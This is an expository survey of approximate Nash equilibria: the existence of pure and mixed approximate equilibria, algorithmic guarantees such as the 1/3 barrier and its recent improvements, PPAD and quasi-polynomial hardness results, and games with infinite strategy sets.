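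Better factors are possible when there are fixed limits on the ratios between players' weights and between cost coefficients, as Ren, Wu and colleagues (2022) assumed in *ρ/(1-ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes*. Letting players make large improvements then leads quickly to an approximate equilibrium whose tolerance is close to the one in the formula with W. For quadratic costs and weights that differ by at most a factor of 2, the formula gives about 1.71.

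*PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) proves that if costs need not be polynomials, finding an α-approximate equilibrium in a congestion game is PLS-complete for any computable α, even with equal weights. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a local optimum when each improving step is easy to find but the number of steps may be very large. The proof starts from a logic puzzle whose clauses have weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that each clause outweighs all the lighter ones combined. It turns this puzzle into a game where any improvement to the solution cuts some player's cost by at least a factor of α, so players cannot stop early despite the tolerance.

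Such games seem to depend on finely tuned costs. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) shows that if small random errors affect the costs of a game with equal weights, players who keep making large enough improvements reach a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium in expected polynomial time, for any ε > 0.

### Auctions with a single bidding multiplier

Online advertisers may take part in millions of auctions a day, too many to plan each bid separately. Instead, they commonly estimate the value of each advertising slot and bid that value times a pacing multiplier, a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every slot. Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, studied the game in which bidders choose these multipliers and the highest bidder for each slot wins it and pays their bid.

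Suppose bidder 1 values a banner at 0.5 and a video slot at 1, while bidder 2 values them at 0.5 and 0.3. Bidder 1 wins ties. There are three possible outcomes:

- If bidder 2 wins both slots, bidder 1 earns nothing, but could win the video slot with a multiplier of at most 0.3 and earn at least 0.7.
- If bidder 1 wins both, bidder 2 earns nothing and would outbid bidder 1 for the banner, unless bidder 1's multiplier is 1. At that multiplier bidder 1 earns nothing either, and would do better to bid less and win only the video slot.
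- If bidder 2 wins the banner and bidder 1 the video slot, each would lower their bids until they only just won. Bidder 2's multiplier would have to be barely above bidder 1's, and bidder 1's only 0.3 times bidder 2's. Both are possible only near zero, where bidder 1 could win both slots for almost nothing.

In the last case, the equilibrium conditions would require bidder 1's multiplier to be both at least 0.36 and at most 0.19. This game therefore has no pure Nash equilibrium, nor an approximate one with an additive tolerance of ε = 0.08.

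Now suppose there are 50 copies of each slot. Each bidder still has a single multiplier, so every payoff and every gain from deviating is 50 times as large, and no ε-equilibrium exists for ε up to 4. In general, for any even number m of items, some games have no ε-equilibrium for ε up to m/25. This bound grows because the payoffs do, and 0.08 per pair of slots is always about 5 per cent of what bidder 1's slots are worth. Adding items therefore doesn't bring these games closer to having an equilibrium, whereas adding players with little influence did in the enlarged version of matching pennies.

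Deciding whether such an auction game has an ε-equilibrium is NP-complete, even if ε grows almost in proportion to the number of items. It becomes feasible if the number of bidders or the number of items is fixed. When an exact equilibrium exists, the winners' total value for their slots is at least 63 per cent of the highest possible total.

The result also depends on bidders choosing their multipliers freely. In an earlier model of the same kind of auction, bidders have budgets, and a market-clearing condition instead ties each bidder's multiplier to how much of the budget the bidder spends. That model always has an equilibrium, which can be found in polynomial time. But it is a market equilibrium, and a bidder might still gain by choosing a different multiplier.

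### Searching for the best tolerance in a given game

A worst-case bound may be larger than a particular game requires. In the lorry game, the general guarantee for quadratic costs is 4/3, but 36/35 is enough. *Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for the smallest workable factor in a given game. It covers games in which some choices must be whole numbers, such as how many power plants to switch on, and in which one player's choices can limit what another can do. Each player i may have a cost of up to αᵢ times the best available cost plus a fixed amount βᵢ.

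For a given set of tolerances, the method searches for an approximate equilibrium, a profile that keeps every player within their tolerance. It first drops the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easier to solve. If the solution includes a fraction, such as 2.4 plants, the method splits the search into one branch with at most 2 plants and another with at least 3. If the choices are whole numbers but some player exceeds their tolerance, it adds a constraint, called a cut, that excludes this solution but no approximate equilibrium. The search ends when the method finds an approximate equilibrium or has ruled out every branch.

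A binary search then narrows down the smallest α. In the lorry game, an equilibrium exists at α = 2 because there are two players. Repeatedly halving the interval between 1 and 2 gives equilibria at 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, 1.0625 and 1.03125 but none at 1.0156, and further steps converge to 36/35. A branch that contains no equilibrium at one α contains none at a smaller α, so the method can skip that branch whenever it lowers α.

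The search will finish if players cannot restrict each other's choices and each player has only finitely many different sets of best responses. If players can restrict each other, each new cut may remove less than the one before, and the search could go on forever. Duguet and colleagues describe a fallback for some of these games. When the same whole-number choices keep recurring, the method fixes them in a separate branch and uses a different type of cut there.

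## Approximate mixed equilibrium and the cost of computing it

Once players may randomise, every finite game has an exact equilibrium, so existence no longer depends on a tolerance. But no known algorithm finds an equilibrium of every game in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the payoff table. Computer scientists therefore ask how small a tolerance ε a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. They rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so every profile is a 1-equilibrium and only exact equilibria are 0-equilibria.

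### Four meanings of "approximate"

A mixed profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε in expected payoff by changing strategy. This condition limits only the average loss, so a player can still occasionally use a bad action. Suppose action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, whatever anyone else does. A player who chooses B with probability 0.01 loses only 0.01 on average, which a 0.01-equilibrium allows.

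In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability is within ε of a best response. Playing B occasionally now violates this condition for every ε below 1. Any well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium, because if every action in a mixture is within ε of a best response, so is the mixture.

A profile can also be close to an exact equilibrium, meaning that each player could reach it by moving only a little probability between actions. In a two-player game, if neither player has to move more than δ, neither has a regret above 3δ. But a profile with small regrets can be far from any exact equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains a player only 0.01, mutual cooperation is a well-supported 0.01-equilibrium, yet both players would have to switch entirely to defecting to reach the only exact equilibrium.

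Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein introduced a weak version of ε-equilibrium in 2016. In an (ε, η)-weak equilibrium, up to a share η of the players can gain more than ε by deviating. Suppose 100 pairs of people play matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and everyone shows heads. Every Row player wins and has no regret, but every Column player could gain 1 by switching to tails. The profile is a weak equilibrium with η = 1/2, even at ε = 0, but not an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

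| Profile | Largest regret | Largest shortfall of an action in use | Most probability a player must move to reach an exact equilibrium | Players who can gain more than 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players choose B 1% of the time | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | None |
| Mutual cooperation in the dilemma | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | None |
| 100 pairs, everyone shows heads | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Half |

A smaller ε gives more precise predictions. In a single game of matching pennies with these payoffs, ε = 0.01 keeps each player's probability of heads between about 49 and 51 per cent. At ε = 0.31, close to the best tolerance that a fast algorithm can guarantee for all two-player games, one player can show heads with a probability of 95 per cent. The same ε is an even looser tolerance if the game has a very bad action that nobody uses, because that action widens the payoff range against which ε is measured.

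### Turning a small regret into a well-supported equilibrium

In a two-player game, deleting the actions that fall too far short of a best response quickly turns an ε²/8-equilibrium into a well-supported ε-equilibrium. For ε = 0.2, the starting point is a 0.005-equilibrium. Each player gives a total probability of at most 0.05 to actions that fall short of a best response by more than 0.1, because otherwise the player's average shortfall would exceed 0.005. Deleting these actions and sharing out their probability among the player's other actions gives a well-supported 0.2-equilibrium.

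Each player's strategy has moved by at most 0.05, so the expected payoff of any opposing action has changed by at most 0.05. Before the trimming, each action that was kept had a payoff at most 0.1 below the best. The best payoff may have risen by 0.05 and the kept action's payoff fallen by 0.05, so the gap is now at most 0.2. For a general ε, the cut-off is ε/2 and each strategy moves by at most ε/4. The same trimming works with more players, but the starting regret has to be smaller because the changes in everyone's strategies add up.

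The conversion is useful only when the starting regret is tiny. From ε = 0.31 it gives a bound of √(8 × 0.31), or about 1.57, which is worthless when payoffs cannot exceed 1. Researchers have therefore developed separate algorithms for well-supported equilibria, with weaker guarantees. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) lists polynomial-time guarantees of 2/3 from 2010 and 0.6528 from 2019. Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Evangelos Markakis later lowered the guarantee to just above 1/2.

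### Sampling a few actions

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003 that every two-player game with n actions per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses at most about

k = 12 ln n / ε²

actions. The proof resembles the one for games in which each player has little influence. Start from an exact mixed equilibrium and draw k actions independently from each player's mixture. Then let each player randomise over their own sample, so that an action drawn three times has probability 3/k.

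Row's payoff from a given action against Column's sample is the average of k independent draws, and its expected value is the payoff against Column's original mixture. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−kε²/2), which is 2/n⁶ with k as above. The same bound applies to Column's payoffs. The two players have 2n actions between them, so all of these payoffs are within ε/2 of their expected values with probability at least 1 − 4/n⁵.

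In the exact equilibrium, every action that Row uses earns the best available payoff v. Row's sample contains only such actions, so each earns at least v − ε/2 against Column's sample, and none of Row's actions earns more than v + ε/2. The same holds for Column. The samples therefore form a well-supported ε-equilibrium. The argument also works with fewer draws, just over 2 ln(4n)/ε².

| Actions per player | Draws at ε = 0.5 | Draws at ε = 0.1 |
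|---|---|---|
| 100 | 221 | 5,526 |
| 10,000 | 442 | 11,052 |
| 1,000,000 | 663 | 16,579 |

At ε = 0.1 the formula gives no useful bound for games with 100 or 10,000 actions, because it requires more draws than there are actions. In a game with a million actions, it guarantees that each player needs at most 1.7 per cent of them.

The samples in the proof come from an exact equilibrium, which is unknown at the outset, but an algorithm can try every possible pair of samples and check each one in about n²ᵏ steps. The exponent grows slowly, because k grows with ln n, so the running time is quasi-polynomial. It eventually exceeds any fixed power of n but stays far below an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

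The search is impractical. With 1,000 actions per player and ε = 0.5, the sharper formula gives 67 draws and about 10²¹⁵ pairs of samples to try. At ε = 0.1, the search based on 12 ln n / ε² is faster than checking every pair of action sets, which takes about 4ⁿ steps, only when each player has more than about 270,000 actions. Both searches then take more than 10 to the power 160,000 steps. The theorem matters because it proves that simple approximate equilibria always exist and that, for constant ε, finding one takes much less than exponential time as the number of actions grows.

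### Why an exact equilibrium is hard to find

Nash's theorem guarantees that a mixed equilibrium exists. NP-completeness, the usual evidence that a problem is hard, therefore does not suit the search for one, because it concerns problems in which a solution may or may not exist. Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in the 1990s for searches of this kind, where a solution is guaranteed.

The model problem in PPAD, End-of-the-Line, concerns a huge graph in which each node has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Two small circuits compute the nodes that come before and after any given node. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end, which must exist because every line has two. But if each node's name is 100 bits long, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, and nobody knows a general method much faster than following the arrows.

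Finding an approximate mixed equilibrium can be turned into following such a line. Suppose we divide the space of mixed profiles into tiny cells and label each corner by the direction in which Nash's 1951 map moves it. A cell whose corners have every label lies near a point that the map hardly moves, which is an approximate equilibrium. A cell that lacks one particular label has either no faces with all the remaining labels or exactly two, so a path that enters through one such face can leave through the other. A path that starts at the edge of the space can end only at a cell with every label.

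Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the much harder converse, that any PPAD problem can be turned into a game, so finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. In the proofs, a player's probability of choosing one of two actions represents a number, and small groups of players do arithmetic on these numbers.

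Copying a probability from one player to another takes three players. Suppose the input player chooses action 1 with probability a and the output player chooses action 1 with probability c. A middle player bets on one of them and earns 1 if that player chooses 1. The output player earns 1 for choosing 1 when the middle player bets on the input, or for choosing 0 when the middle player bets on the output. If c were below a, the middle player would always bet on the input, so the output player would always choose 1, and c could not be below a. If c were above a, the output player would always choose 0, so c could not be above a. Therefore c = a in every equilibrium. The same reasoning shows that c is within ε of a in a well-supported ε-equilibrium. This is why hardness proofs often use well-supported equilibria and then apply the ε²/8 conversion.

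Other groups add, scale and compare numbers, and with enough of them a game can simulate the circuits of End-of-the-Line. A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player equilibria would therefore solve every problem in PPAD. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete even with a tolerance ε that shrinks like one over a fixed power of n. With three or more players, exact equilibria may involve irrational numbers, as in Nash's poker example, and finding one is complete for FIXP, a class at least as hard as PPAD. However, linear programming can find exact equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, and correlated equilibria of any game with an explicit payoff table, in polynomial time.

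### A three-step algorithm for ε = 1/2

Large constant tolerances are another matter. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published this algorithm in 2006:

1. Pick any action i for Row.
2. Find Column's best response j to i.
3. Find Row's best response k to j.

Column plays j, and Row plays i and k with probability 1/2 each. Since k is a best response to j, and Row loses at most 1 by playing i instead, Row's regret is at most 1/2. Since j is a best response to i, and Column loses at most 1 by playing j against k, Column's regret is also at most 1/2.

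In Shapley's game, if i is 1, then j and k are both 3, so Row plays 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each and Column plays 3. Row earns 1/2 on average and could earn 1 by always playing 3, so Row's regret is 1/2. Column also earns 1/2 and cannot do better. Both players earn more than the 1/3 they get in the exact equilibrium.

Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi showed in 2007 that in large games with n actions per player, no method that uses somewhat fewer than log₂ n actions for each player can guarantee a regret below 1/2. Suppose each cell of the payoff table gives 1 to a randomly chosen player and 0 to the other. If Row uses that few actions, Column almost certainly has an action that wins against all of them, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Both players could therefore earn 1 by deviating. Their payoffs sum to 1, so one of them currently earns at most 1/2 and has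 a regret of at least 1/2.

### Walking downhill on regret

Better guarantees required linear programs that spread probability over many actions. The most successful line of work began in 2008 with Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis, whose algorithm tries to minimize the larger of the two players' regrets over all pairs of mixed strategies. This quantity is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. The algorithm first makes the two regrets equal without raising the larger one. A linear program then finds the direction in which the larger regret falls fastest, and the algorithm takes a small step that way. It repeats this until no direction reduces the larger regret noticeably.

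The resulting stationary profile (x, y) may still have a regret g well above zero, because some local minima of g are above zero. However, the last linear program also yields x̂, a best response to y, and ŷ, a best response to x. Let λ be what Row would lose by playing x instead of x̂ against ŷ, and let μ be what Column would lose by playing y instead of ŷ against x̂.

Suppose Column alone starts to move from y towards ŷ. Column's regret falls at rate g, while Row's changes at rate λ − g. Because no direction leads downhill, there is a weight ρ between 0 and 1 for which

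ρ(λ − g) − (1 − ρ)g ≥ 0,

so g ≤ ρλ. The same weight works for a move by Row alone and gives g ≤ (1 − ρ)μ. Together, these imply

g ≤ λμ/(λ + μ).

Regret at (x, y) can thus be high only if λ and μ are both large. In that case (x̂, ŷ) has low regret, because Row earns at least λ there and so can gain at most 1 − λ by deviating, while Column can gain at most 1 − μ. Choosing whichever profile has lower regret guarantees ε = 0.382, with the worst case at λ = 1 and μ = 0.618.

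Tsaknakis and Spirakis improved on this by mixing. If λ is larger than μ, Column has the larger bound on regret at (x̂, ŷ). Row can reduce Column's regret by returning to x with some probability p, because ŷ is a best response to x. Column's regret is then at most (1 − p)(1 − μ), and Row's is at most 1 − λ + pλ. The best p makes both bounds equal to

(1 − μ)/(1 + λ − μ).

The algorithm uses whichever profile has the lower regret. The worst case is now near λ = 0.813 and μ = 0.583, which gives a guarantee of 0.3393 plus an arbitrarily small error from stopping the descent slightly early.

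That figure remained the best known for about fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis lowered it to 1/3 in 2022. They added one more candidate strategy for each player, a best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's two strategies. For each algorithm, there are games on which it does no better than its guarantee, so further progress required new candidates rather than a sharper analysis.

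### Below one third

In October 2026, Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* reduced the guarantee to about 0.30954. Their algorithm keeps the descent but replaces the final step. The new step fixes Row's strategy x̂ and finds the strategy for Column that minimizes the larger of the two players' regrets. This is a linear program, because with Row's strategy fixed, each player's regret is the largest of several linear functions of Column's strategy. The solution also yields a new strategy for Row, which the algorithm fixes in a second round. The algorithm also repeats this procedure with the roles swapped.

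These four linear programs produce four candidate profiles. For the fifth, each player mixes their stationary strategy with their best response from the descent, and the algorithm searches for the pair of mixing probabilities with the lowest regret. It then returns the candidate with the lowest regret of the five. To prove the guarantee, Li and Li suppose that all five candidates have a regret above some r. The properties of the linear programs then reduce to a few inequalities in a few variables, whatever the size of the game, and these cannot all hold if r exceeds 0.30954.

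Li and Li used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to propose and refine candidate algorithms and develop the proof. Codex worked with building blocks from their earlier research on automating such analyses. They began after Davit Gondauri wrote to them about a preprint with a guarantee of 1/3 minus 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Tang, Ding and Fang (2026) note in *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* that Gondauri has since lowered the figure to 0.30919.

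| Year | Guaranteed ε, two players | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.75 | Mixing a few actions |
| 2006 | 0.5 | Two best responses |
| 2007 | 0.382 | Sampling and linear programs |
| 2010 | 0.364 | Equilibrium of a related zero-sum game, then an adjustment |
| 2008 | 0.3393 | Descent, then mixing |
| 2022 | 0.3333 | Descent, with an extra best response |
| 2026 | 0.3095 | Descent, then linear programs that limit both regrets |
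| 2026 | 0.3092 | A refinement by Gondauri |

The guaranteed regret can be smaller in symmetric games, in which swapping the players' roles swaps their payoffs. Jaillet and Farina use an auxiliary zero-sum game in which the first player picks two actions, i and j, and the second player picks one action, k. The first player earns the original game's payoff for i against k, minus the payoff for k against j. If this game's value is v, the second player's optimal mixture has a regret of at most v when both players use it in the original game. The first player's optimal mixture over i earns at least 2v against itself, so its regret is at most 1 − 2v. The better of the two mixtures therefore has a regret of at most 1/3.

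Jaillet and Farina then improve the second candidate repeatedly. In each repair, they solve another zero-sum game, restricted to actions that are nearly best responses to the current mixture, and blend its solution into that mixture. One repair gives 0.323, at most 13 repairs give 0.3, and the limit is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

### More than two players

A standard construction turns any algorithm that finds an α-approximate equilibrium (one with ε = α) for r players into one that finds a θ-approximate equilibrium for r + 1 players, where θ = 1/(2 − α). It fixes an arbitrary action s for the new player and runs the algorithm on the others. The new player then chooses s with probability θ and otherwise a best response to the others' strategies. The new player's regret is at most θ. An original player's regret is at most α when the new player chooses s and at most 1 otherwise, so on average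 it is at most θα + 1 − θ = θ.

Starting from one player with no regret, this method gives a guarantee of 1/2 for two players, 2/3 for three and 1 − 1/m for m. A better starting point helps only a little. In 2026 Hanyu Li, Dongchen Li and Xiaotie Deng used a large language model and automated analysis to find a three-player algorithm with a guarantee just above 1/2. Extending it to more players gives about 2/3 for four players and 8/9 for ten, compared with 9/10 for ten using the basic method.

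Tang and colleagues improved the rate in November 2026. For any σ below about 1.587, they guarantee 1 − σ/m once the number of players is large enough. Their algorithm reduces the largest regret by descent. Whenever no direction reduces it further, the algorithm makes a repair by moving some players towards better responses, using a record of earlier repairs to decide which players to move and how far. The margin below the trivial value of 1 is almost 59 per cent wider than before, but it still shrinks to zero as m grows.

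### Limits on any fast algorithm

The best guarantees from fast algorithms for two players are far from zero, and there is strong evidence that no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to it. Aviad Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that for some constant ε above 0, finding an ε-equilibrium of an n-by-n game takes about n^(log n) steps. The sampling search is therefore nearly optimal at that tolerance. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which states that End-of-the-Line takes roughly 2ⁿ steps when its circuits have size n. The constant is small and unspecified, so nobody knows whether a fast algorithm could guarantee 0.2 or 0.1.

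A technique called birthday repetition shows where the exponent log n comes from. It starts with a hard game on a network that has m players on each side, where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours on the other side. It turns this into a two-player game, with one player for each side of the network. Each of them chooses a block of players on their side and names an action for everyone in it. Two blocks of about √m players have a few links between them on average, enough to test whether the named actions fit together. With m = 10,000, each block has 100 players, and each player in the new game has about 2¹⁰⁷ actions. In general, the number of actions N is about 2^√m, so a problem that takes 2ᵐ steps becomes one that takes about N^(log N) steps.

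This method gives a weaker bound when ε shrinks as the game grows. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) closed the gap by giving one player a few large blocks and the other many small ones. The player with large blocks can use only a limited set of action combinations, which keeps the number of actions down. For any ε that falls slowly to zero and stays well above 1/√N, the resulting lower bound has an exponent of nearly (log N)/ε², which matches the sampling search. Halving ε therefore roughly quadruples the exponent, and no algorithm can avoid this if the underlying assumptions hold.

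*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every constant ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. The proof converts a hard two-player game G into a game H with more players. Each player in H proposes a list of action profiles of G, one for each of several rounds. In each round, a filter scores the proposed profiles by how well their actions do against the mixture of everyone's proposals, and cuts the weight of lists with low scores. A player earns 1 if the filter never cuts their list and 0 otherwise.

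If each round removes 10 per cent of the total weight, less than 1 per cent remains after 44 rounds, so the players' average payoff is below 0.01. Suppose that no round's mixture of proposals contains an approximate equilibrium of G. Then in every round many proposals score well below the best, and a player who always names the highest-scoring profile almost certainly avoids every cut. Each player could therefore earn close to 1 by deviating, so their strategies are not an ε-equilibrium of H even for ε = 0.9. Anyone who finds a 0.9-equilibrium of H can therefore extract an approximate equilibrium of G from it.

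The problem remains hard for the weak version, even if 99 per cent of the players may violate the bound, though the hardness requires more players. At ε = 0.9 it requires more than ten, because the 1 − 1/m algorithm handles games with up to ten players.

In some large games, well-supported ε-equilibria are harder to find than ε-equilibria. Suppose each player has two actions and a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on only a few neighbours. If everyone chooses by tossing a fair coin, each player earns the average of their two payoffs and could gain at most 1/2 by switching, so this is a 1/2-equilibrium. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos proved that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2, so an efficient algorithm probably cannot guarantee a smaller constant than the coin toss does. Finding a well-supported ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant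 ε below 1.

All these limits apply to an algorithm that knows everyone's payoffs. Players who know only their own payoffs face further limits on how quickly they can reach an equilibrium by communicating.

### What the limits assume today

These results are all conditional, because nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for End-of-the-Line would also give one for finding exact equilibria of two-player games. The quasi-polynomial limits depend on the stronger hypothesis about how long End-of-the-Line takes. Two results from autumn 2026 bear on that hypothesis and on a related conjecture.

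The first concerns the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables has a solution takes time exponential in n. OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude refuted it with faster algorithms for 3-SAT, the standard version of the problem. Deng and colleagues explain that the PPAD version survives because the new algorithms divide the exponent only by a power of log n, which the PPAD hypothesis already allows. If n is a million, for example, dividing the exponent by log₂ n reduces 2^1,000,000 steps to about 2^50,000, which is still far too many. A faster algorithm for logical formulas also does not automatically give a faster one for End-of-the-Line.

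The other result settles the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2016. The conjecture concerns circuits whose gates add, scale, copy and compare numbers between 0 and 1, with loops allowed. Finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard. The conjecture, as formulated in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), is that the problem stays PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates can fail completely. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions above which versions of the problem become easy.

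According to *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026), the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that weak equilibria are PPAD-hard to find in games where each player's payoff is a sum of two-player interactions. Its proposers hoped to use it to prove the quasi-polynomial limit for two-player games, but Aviad Rubinstein found a proof that did not need it. Golowich's bound for shrinking ε relies on both the conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD.

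Deng and colleagues report that OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026, using a conversion that makes the problem only slightly larger. The size matters because a conversion that squared it would weaken a lower bound of 2ⁿ to 2^√n. Golowich's limit therefore now depends only on the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, as the limits of Rubinstein and of Deng and colleagues already did. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), a study of markets that allocate goods without money, mentions the proof but still states the conjecture as a hypothesis.

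## Infinite games, where even mixed equilibrium can fail

Nash's theorem requires a closed and bounded set of mixed strategies and payoffs that vary continuously with them. Every finite game meets these conditions, but an infinite game may not, because there is no largest choice, payoffs jump when an action changes slightly, or play goes on forever. Many of these games still have an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0, but some do not.

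### Naming the larger number

In 1945 Abraham Wald described a game in which two players each name a whole number. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, and a tie gives both players 0. For any mixture a player uses, there is a number that the player exceeds less than 1 per cent of the time. An opponent who names the next number up wins at least 99 per cent of the time and has an average payoff of at least 0.98.

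The same argument works for any percentage, so each player can always earn nearly 1 by deviating. Because the winnings sum to zero, at least one player averages zero or less and could gain nearly 1 or more by deviating, so the game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. At ε = 1 every tie is an ε-equilibrium, but a tolerance of half the payoff range is too loose to be useful.

A game with unlimited choices can still have an approximate equilibrium if the extra gain from a larger choice shrinks towards zero. If a single player names a number n and earns 1 − 1/n, no number is best, but every number from 100 upwards earns within 0.01 of the upper limit of 1. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, credit Stef Tijs with a general version of this idea from 1981. Suppose that for every ε > 0, each player has a finite list of actions that, whatever the others do,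 includes one that no other action beats by more than ε. Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium of the finite game in which players use only their lists, and no one can gain more than ε by choosing an action outside them. Wald's game has no such lists, because every number on a list that ends at N loses to N + 1.

### Continuous payoffs

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game with finitely many players has a mixed equilibrium if every action set is compact and every payoff is continuous. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive.

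Suppose each player picks a number from 0 to 1, and moving one's own number by a distance d changes one's payoff by at most d. If we restrict the players to the 50 numbers 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, every number from 0 to 1 is within 0.01 of an allowed one, so any mixed equilibrium of the finite game is a 0.01-equilibrium of the original. A finer grid gives a smaller tolerance. As the grid becomes finer, compactness ensures that some subsequence of these equilibria converges, and continuity ensures that the payoffs converge too, so the limit is an exact equilibrium.

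Peng and Peng (2026), in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, proved that exact equilibria require a stronger axiom than approximate ones. Reverse mathematics identifies the axioms a theorem needs by deriving them from the theorem. It usually starts from a weak system called RCA₀, which roughly guarantees only the sets that a computer program can calculate. Peng and Peng showed that RCA₀ is enough to prove that every continuous game has approximate equilibria, with rational probabilities on finitely many actions. The existence of exact equilibria is equivalent to a further axiom, weak Kőnig's lemma. This lemma states that an infinite tree has an infinite path if each node has at most two branches.

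Peng and Peng show why with a one-player game. The player chooses an infinite string of 0s and 1s, given an infinite tree whose nodes are finite strings of 0s and 1s. For each m, the player loses 2⁻ᵐ if the first m digits are not a node of the tree. The player can lose less than 0.001 by finding a node with ten digits and adding zeros forever, which takes only a finite search, but losing nothing requires finding an infinite path. A program can describe some infinite trees whose infinite paths no program can compute. In the games built on these trees, a program can find an action as close to optimal as we like but never an exactly optimal one. Mixing does not help, because a program could extract a path from any optimal mixture. They also found that exact equilibria require the same axiom in symmetric two-player zero-sum games with very smooth payoffs.

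### Payoffs that jump

Khan and colleagues use a game between two shops to show the effect of a single jump in the payoffs. Customers are spread evenly along a 1-kilometre road. Shop 1 may open anywhere up to the 800-metre mark, and shop 2 anywhere from that mark onwards. Each customer goes to the nearer shop, and if both shops open at the mark, they split the customers equally.

Shop 2 does best at the mark, wherever shop 1 stands. Shop 1 then does better the closer it gets to the mark without reaching it. It attracts 79.9 per cent of customers from 2 metres away and 79.95 per cent from 1 metre away, but only 50 per cent at the mark itself. Shop 1 therefore has no best location, so the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. However, if shop 1 stands 2 metres short of the mark and shop 2 stands at it, neither can gain more than 0.1 per cent of the customers by moving.

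Jumps in payoffs can also rule out ε-equilibria. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe gave an example in 1957 in which two generals each divide one unit of force between two battlefields. General 2 has another half unit permanently stationed at the second battlefield. The larger force at each battlefield takes it. General 1 earns 1 by taking either battlefield, 0 by tying one and losing the other, and −1 by losing both. General 2's payoff is the negative of General 1's.

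Whatever mixture General 1 uses, General 2 has a reply that holds General 1's average payoff to 1/3, or as close to it as we like. If General 1 sends less than half a unit to the first battlefield at least a third of the time, General 2 sends just under half a unit there. Otherwise, General 2 sends a full unit there. Yet whatever mixture General 2 uses, General 1 has a reply that averages at least 3/7. So if General 1 averages v at some profile of mixed strategies, General 1 could gain at least 3/7 − v by deviating, and General 2 could gain at least v − 1/3. These gains add up to at least 2/21, so one of the generals could gain at least 1/21. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/21, or about 0.048.

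Many economic games whose payoffs jump still have exact equilibria, and in 1999 Philip Reny gave a widely used test for them, called better-reply security. Suppose a sequence of profiles approaches one that is not an equilibrium, and the players' payoffs approach some limit. The test requires that some player has a strategy that earns strictly more than their payoff in that limit, even if the others deviate slightly from the non-equilibrium profile. If a game with compact action sets passed the test but had no equilibrium, these improvements could be combined into one continuous rule for changing strategies. That rule would have a fixed point, where some player would have to gain without changing strategy, which is impossible.

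A bidder in an auction can often pass this test by bidding a little more than a rival, because the higher bid still wins if the rival's bid moves slightly. The two shops fail it. As shop 1 approaches the mark, the shops' shares approach 0.8 and 0.2, but no location earns shop 1 more than 0.8, and none guarantees shop 2 a share above 0.2 by any margin.

In 1990, Leo Simon and William Zame instead proposed making the tie-breaking rule part of the solution. Wherever payoffs jump, the analyst may replace them with a limit of nearby payoffs or an average of such limits. Simon and Zame proved that if the action sets are compact, some choice of these payoffs produces a game with a mixed equilibrium. In the shop game, the rule would give 80 per cent of the customers to shop 1 when both shops stand at the mark, so neither shop could gain by moving away.

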